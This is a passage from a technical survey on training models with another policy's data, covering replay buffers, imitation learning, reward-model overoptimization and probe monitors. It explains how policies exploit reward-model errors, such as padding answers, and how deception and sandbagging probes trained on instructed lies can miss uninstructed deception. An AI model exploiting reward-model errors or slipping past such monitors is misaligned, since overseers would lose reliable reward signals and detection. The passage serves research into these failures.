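If both variances are 1 and the old data have no bias, using equal shares of old and new data reduces the error from 1 to 0.5. If the squared bias Δ² is 4, equal shares raise the error to 1.5, but a replay share of one sixth still reduces it to 0.83. A small amount of replay therefore helps in this model even when the old data are biased.

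But this compares a batch of new data with the same batch plus some old data. When replay replaces half of the new responses, both variances double to 2. If there is no bias, equal shares then give an error of 1, the same as a full batch of new responses. In that case, replay reduces the number of new responses that must be generated but does not lower the variance.

### When replay has helped and when it has failed

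Replay saves generation time only if the system generates fewer new responses, because extra updates don't save time by themselves. In one test, *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) found that one large update per batch of new responses took 149 seconds, while eight smaller updates took 158. The method of Yoo and colleagues generates as many responses as GRPO but trains on more of them. With the same number of training tokens and only 86 percent as many prompts, their 4B model still beat GRPO by 0.75 points on four contest benchmarks.

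Other evidence for replay also depends on mixing old and new data. *ExGRPO* (Zhan et al., 2026) reports average gains of 3.5 points on math and 7.6 on general benchmarks for models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. *Squeeze the Soaked Sponge* introduced ReMix, which combines current and past data to make more updates per new response. In Mao and colleagues' test on the 1.5B model, ReMix averaged 54.5 percent, between GRPO and POPO.

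By contrast, Tian and colleagues found that reusing a fixed share of the previous step's responses slowed a 4B model's learning and lowered its final performance. In Ma and colleagues' control tests, replay did not help on a simple navigation task or on grade-school math that the model could already solve.

The evidence on diversity is mixed too. With a buffer, Arnal and colleagues' models improved more when they had several attempts at a problem than when they had one. In Yoo and colleagues' 4B runs, the share of problems solved at least once in 8 or 16 attempts rose from 42.0 to 48.9 percent. *DyJR* (2026) keeps successful answers for up to eight steps so the policy doesn't lose alternative solutions early in training.

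Replay can also lock in poor early solutions. In a protein search task in *POETS* (2026), GRPO overfitted to early candidates when it used a replay buffer, while a group of policies that shared most of one network benefited from replay. A very small buffer can also cause overfitting. *ArCHer* (2024) trained a language model to play a guessing game, and learning was unstable when the buffer held only the latest 48 games. Learning was stable with larger buffers, but increasing their size beyond a certain point made no further difference.

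No single age limit fits all of these results. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, a model wrote eight responses to each of about 40,000 prompts and then trained on this fixed dataset. With small batches, it made 1,259 updates and averaged 44.2 percent on five math benchmarks, compared with 41.9 percent after 157 updates with large batches. The extra updates outweighed the greater staleness. Each run made only one pass through the data, so the test provides evidence about using old data but not about reusing it. Batch size and learning rate can also greatly affect how much each update changes a policy.

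A more direct approach is to measure how far the policy has moved. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026) found that older groups of responses were less likely to pass a test of this drift, but some of the newest also failed. On Countdown, Mao and colleagues got similar accuracy whether they chose groups with a small KL divergence or took the newest ones, but measuring the divergence increased the training time from 3.2 to 4.8 hours. Their buffer held only five batches, so all the candidates were fairly recent. Measuring drift may be more useful in a larger buffer.

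*Prompt replay* (2026) stores only prompts, preferably those the model solves about half the time, and the current policy generates new answers to them. This changes the mix of prompts, but all the answers come from the policy being trained. It can reduce the number of answers generated for prompts that are too easy or too hard, but the model still has to generate every answer it trains on.

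## Imitators, reward models and monitors fitted to another policy's data

People also train models other than policies on another policy's records. An imitator learns from an expert's actions, a reward model from comparisons of an earlier policy's responses, and a monitor often from text that another model wrote. All three can later receive inputs that are rare in their training data.

### Why an imitator's mistakes compound

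Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert, such as a human driver. Its simplest form, behavior cloning, is supervised learning in which the inputs are situations from the expert's runs and the labels are the expert's actions. When the learner acts alone, a mistake can take it to situations the expert never got into. This is covariate shift, because the learner's actions change which situations occur but not what the expert would do in any given one.

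Suppose a run has T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and the learner disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the situations the expert encounters.

1. Until its first mistake, the learner follows a path the expert could have taken, so its training error still applies. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most εₜ, the error rate on the expert's situations at that step.
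2. After the mistake, the training error says nothing about the learner's behavior. In the worst case, every remaining step costs 1, which adds at most T.
3. The expected extra cost is therefore at most T · (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T). The error rates add up to Tε, so the bound is T²ε.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that the cost does grow this fast on some problems. If ε is 0.001 at every step and the learner never recovers from a mistake, a run of 100 steps contains about 4.9 wrong steps on average, and a run of 200 steps about 18.8. In the situations the expert encounters, the same learner would average 0.1 mistakes over 100 steps and 0.2 over 200.

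Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation.

1. Record some of the expert's runs and train a policy on them.
2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain on all of it, and go back to step 2.

The dataset mixes situations from every earlier version of the learner, much like a replay buffer. The old labels stay correct because the expert's answer doesn't depend on which policy reached the situation.

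Let ε now be the error rate in situations the learner reaches, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterward. Suppose the expert controls the whole run at first, and the learner then takes over one more step at a time. Each handover adds at most u times the error rate at that step, so the total increase is at most uTε. If the expert can recover quickly, as when a car drifts a little within its lane, u is small and the added loss grows only in proportion to T. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, u can be as large as T, and the bound is T²ε again.

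DAgger also needs a policy family that can imitate the expert reasonably well in all the situations it collects. The proof that it finds a good policy assumes a strongly convex loss, which rules out neural networks. The proof guarantees only that at least one policy in the sequence is good, and that may not be the last one.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game with a track that floats in space. A linear controller steered from small images, and a human supplied the correct steering. With behavior cloning, more laps of human driving did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly identical and none showed how to recover. After 5 rounds of DAgger, the kart almost never fell, and after 15 it never did. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the player trained by behavior cloning often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from farther away, so the training data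 had no examples of a player right next to an obstacle.

DAgger helped much less in handwriting recognition, where it raised accuracy from 83.6 to 85.5 percent. The program read words letter by letter, and its previous guess was only a small part of each input, so earlier mistakes caused less shift for DAgger to correct.

### When cloning is enough, and when it fails badly

The T²ε bound takes the error per step as given. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) instead bounds the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in a run. It assumes a deterministic expert and a finite family of N policies that contains it, with the same policy used at every step. If the learner fits n recorded runs by maximum likelihood, this chance is at most about log(N)/n, however long the runs are. A departure adds at most T to a run's total loss, so the expected extra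 loss grows in proportion to T · log(N)/n, compared with T² · log(N)/n in the older analysis. For 10,000 runs of 100 steps and log(N) = 10, ignoring constants, that is 0.1 instead of 10.

They also prove that asking the expert during training cannot improve on this rate without further assumptions. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap to the expert did not grow with the length of the run.

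This is consistent with the results for DAgger. Foster and colleagues assume a correctly specified model, whereas both models in the DAgger experiments were almost certainly misspecified. A linear controller is unlikely to match a human driver exactly, and the Mario expert was a planner with access to the game's internal state, which the learner could not see.

Continuous actions are harder to imitate because a learner can match a steering angle closely but not exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the error can then grow exponentially with T, even in systems where disturbances quickly die away on their own. Their proof uses two systems that the expert's records do not distinguish well enough, so a policy that imitates the expert closely will destabilize one of them. In a simulation of such a system,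 doing nothing eventually worked better than every learned policy.

The result applies to smooth, deterministic policies, including those trained by offline reinforcement learning. Policies that commit to several actions at a time did better in the simulation, and sufficiently varied demonstrations avoid the problem in theory. Rounding actions to a finite set is also common, but *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) proves that in general the error still grows at least in proportion to T times the sum of the sampling and rounding errors. More data reduces only the sampling error.

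### Reward models under a moving policy

To train a language model on human preferences, developers usually collect pairs of responses from an initial policy and ask people which in each pair is better. They fit a reward model to the answers and then train the policy to score highly on it. The input is a prompt with two responses, and the output is the preferred one. Training changes the responses the policy writes, but a person's preference between two given texts does not depend on which policy wrote them, so this is covariate shift.

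Unlike imitation, training against a reward model gives the policy an incentive to leave the region covered by the reward model's training data. Suppose longer answers were better throughout that data, so the reward model scores them higher. Training then lengthens the policy's answers until they are longer than any in the data and the extra length no longer helps. The score keeps rising because training selects for whatever raises it, including the reward model's errors.

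Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and optimized against those. The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

d · (α - β · d)

when the system picked the best of n responses, and d · (α - β · log d) for reinforcement learning. The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at zero at twice that distance.

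Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to responses outside the training distribution. Random error in the learned score cannot explain it. If the learned score is the sum of the gold score and independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, then half of any gain in the learned score is a gain in the gold score, which keeps rising.

More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

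√min(log M, K).

Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 therefore raises the ceiling by only about 40 percent, and moving the policy further helps only until K reaches about log M. The experiments used reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The square root of log M fitted the peak gold score well, although log M fitted about equally well for the smallest model.

The theorem assumes that pairs are chosen without information about which responses are good. This holds for comparisons from a fixed initial policy but not for comparisons from a policy that has already improved. Aouad and colleagues leave that case for future work.

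### Off-policy corrected reward modeling

If the old comparisons represent the wrong policy, the natural remedy is to weight them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) applies the usual argument about misspecified models. If no reward model in the family matches human preferences exactly, the best one for responses from the initial policy π₁ is generally not the best one for responses from the current policy π. Updates to the policy are then generally wrong, even with unlimited old comparisons.

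Let a be the preferred response to prompt s, b the rejected one, and R the reward model's score. The corrected loss for one comparison is

-w · log σ(R(s, a) - R(s, b)), with w = [π(a|s)/π₁(a|s)] · [π(b|s)/π₁(b|s)],

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. The weight needs two ratios because the current policy would have had to write both responses. The method needs no new responses or labels.

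Retraining the reward model after every update would take too much compute, so the method works in stages. It trains the policy on about 100,000 responses, refits the reward model with new weights, and starts the next stage. Each stage also resets the optimizer and the network that estimates future reward. The KL penalty keeps the policy close to the policy from the start of the stage, instead of π₁ as it normally would.

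On a task of summarizing Reddit posts, the gold reward model scored summaries from Pythia-1B, a small language model, higher than the reference summaries 62.9 percent of the time after ordinary PPO training and 73.6 percent after three stages of the new method. These are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations of 2.7 and 1.7 points. Larger models also improved in single runs, for example from 64.9 to 79.8 percent for one with 6.9 billion parameters. The procedure as a whole therefore seems to work, but it is doubtful that the importance weights are the reason.

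In the language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues flattened the weights by raising them to the power 0.001. This reduces a raw weight of about 5 × 10²¹, which corresponds to a log-ratio of 50, to 1.05. The main experiments also used relative ratios, with a mixture of 90 percent old and 10 percent new, which cap the ratio at 10 before flattening and so keep every weight below about 1.0023. With both changes, even if half the comparisons had a log-ratio of 50 and the other half -50, the effective sample size would be 99.9 percent of the actual sample size, so the resulting reward model is nearly the same as an unweighted one.

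An ablation with one seed suggests another explanation.

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the resets | 60.0% |
| PPO with the new KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Changing only the KL reference produced 7.9 of the 9 points gained by the two-stage method. The three-stage method scored another 3.1 points higher, but single runs differ by about that much. Weakening the ordinary KL penalty also helped, but less than the full method did.

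The missing control is a run that refits the reward model with all weights set to 1 and keeps everything else the same. Refitting alone might help if the new reward model makes somewhat different errors, because the policy would then lose reward for behavior that only the first model scored highly.

Tests of other exponents don't show a benefit from stronger weighting either. With two stages, the win rate was 74.3 percent for an exponent of 0.001, 70.0 for 0.003, 74.3 for 0.01 and 72.2 for 0.03. At 0.03, a log-ratio of 50 becomes a weight of 4.5, so the weights could have had a real effect. The lack of a trend suggests most of these differences are noise. Ackermann and colleagues compare the exponent of 0.001 to taking the geometric mean of the token ratios in a response of 106 tokens, but the geometric mean corresponds to an exponent of 1/106, or about 0.009.

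A toy problem provides better evidence for weighting itself. The actions were points in a plane, the reward model was a network with only four hidden units, and the weights were not flattened. Ordinary training stalled, while three stages with weighted refitting came close to the best policy. Weighting should work here because the model is too simple to be accurate everywhere, and in two dimensions the old data and the new policy's actions overlap enough. Both conditions hold to a lesser degree for language-model responses.

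### Adapting without weights, or with new labels

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) introduces DIAL, which uses labelled old data and unlabelled new data without calculating any ratios. One part of the network learns to tell the internal representations of old and new texts apart. The rest learns to make them indistinguishable while still predicting the old preferences. DIAL measures how far apart the two sets of representations are with the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance by which one distribution has to move to become the other. This distance remains meaningful when the two distributions do not overlap.

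DIAL raised accuracy from 62.1 to 66.1 percent when transferring preferences from English to Korean, Thai and Chinese, and from 67.1 to 70.3 percent when transferring from clean to noisy text. In a harder test, transferring from short arguments to full student essays, DIAL raised the rank correlation with human scores from 0.51 to 0.56, but a model trained on labelled essays reached 0.86.

None of these tests involved a policy that had drifted during training, and the method may work less well in that case. A translation should keep the qualities people care about, so it makes sense for the reward model to ignore the language. But if a policy has started to pad its answers, the padding is one of the main differences between old and new responses, and a reward model trained to ignore such differences might not penalize it.

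Other methods use the current policy's own responses or internal states. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies, and proposes using the policy's hidden states to adapt the scores. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) uses the reward model's scores to sort fresh responses into good and bad, drops the ambiguous ones, and trains the reward model further on the rest. This updates the inputs, but the labels still come from the old reward model. If that model overrates apologies, it may label apologetic responses as good and reinforce the error.

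Ackermann and colleagues tested an earlier method of this type, which creates artificial preferences from clusters of similar responses. It reached 57.1 percent on the summarization task, below ordinary PPO, with a standard deviation of 9.7 points. So new responses do not necessarily help without new judgments.

Asking people to compare the current policy's responses solves this problem in the same way as DAgger, by labelling the inputs that the policy actually produces. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. If the policy covers the distance d in k equal steps, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score should rise by

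β · d · log k.

Four rounds would add about 1.4βd. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, neither of which they tested. Under the formula, each further round adds less than the one before, so going from four rounds to eight adds only half as much as going from one to four.

### Probes trained on responses the model did not write

A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Developers use probes to detect behavior such as deception. Natural examples of such behavior are often rare, so developers train probes on substitutes. They may take responses from another model, or instruct the monitored model to misbehave, and then record the monitored model's activations on the resulting text.

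Kirch and colleagues (2025) tested how well such probes generalize on eight behaviors. The source of the training responses could make a considerable difference, but the size of the effect varied by behavior. They predicted that probes for deception and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) may fail on a model's natural responses. Changing the subject area hurt the probes' performance more than changing how the responses were produced. When natural examples from the right area were unavailable, artificial ones from that area were therefore a better choice than natural ones from another.

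Some of these failures are covariate shift and others are not, depending on what the label means. If the label describes only the text, such as whether a response contains a list, the same text has the same label whoever wrote it. The monitored model also has the same activations when it reads the same prompt and response. Only the frequencies of the texts differ, which is covariate shift. A new subject area is usually covariate shift too, with poor overlap between the old and new data, as long as the same activations still indicate the same behavior.

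When labels describe intentions, the correct label for a text can depend on which model wrote it. A weak model's wrong answer to a chemistry question is an honest mistake, while the same answer from a model that knows better may be sandbagging. The relation between input and output therefore differs between the two models, and no weighting of the weak model's answers can correct for that.

Instructed misbehavior can cause either problem. Suppose a training set has 500 honest responses without special instructions and 500 deceptive ones that follow an instruction to lie. A probe that detects only the instruction classifies all 1,000 correctly but misses every uninstructed lie. The relation between this probe's input and the label changes when uninstructed lies appear, because the absence of an instruction no longer guarantees honesty. If the full activations also contain a separate sign of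 deception, their relation to the label may be unchanged. The problem is then a lack of overlap, since the training data contain no deception without the instruction. Weighting fails in both cases, but examples of uninstructed deception would help with either.

Training the monitored model further can also make a probe outdated. The same text may produce different activations after an update, so a stored activation may no longer indicate the same thing. If the labels depend only on the text, this is easy to fix by running the stored responses through the updated model and refitting the probe on the new activations.

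A labelled sample of the current model's responses can help tell these failures apart. Errors on activations that closely resemble many old examples suggest that the relation has changed, while errors on activations far from any old example suggest poor coverage. Finding enough deceptive responses is difficult. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, labelling 1,000 random responses will turn up only about one, and picking the responses with the highest probe scores will tend to miss those the probe cannot detect.
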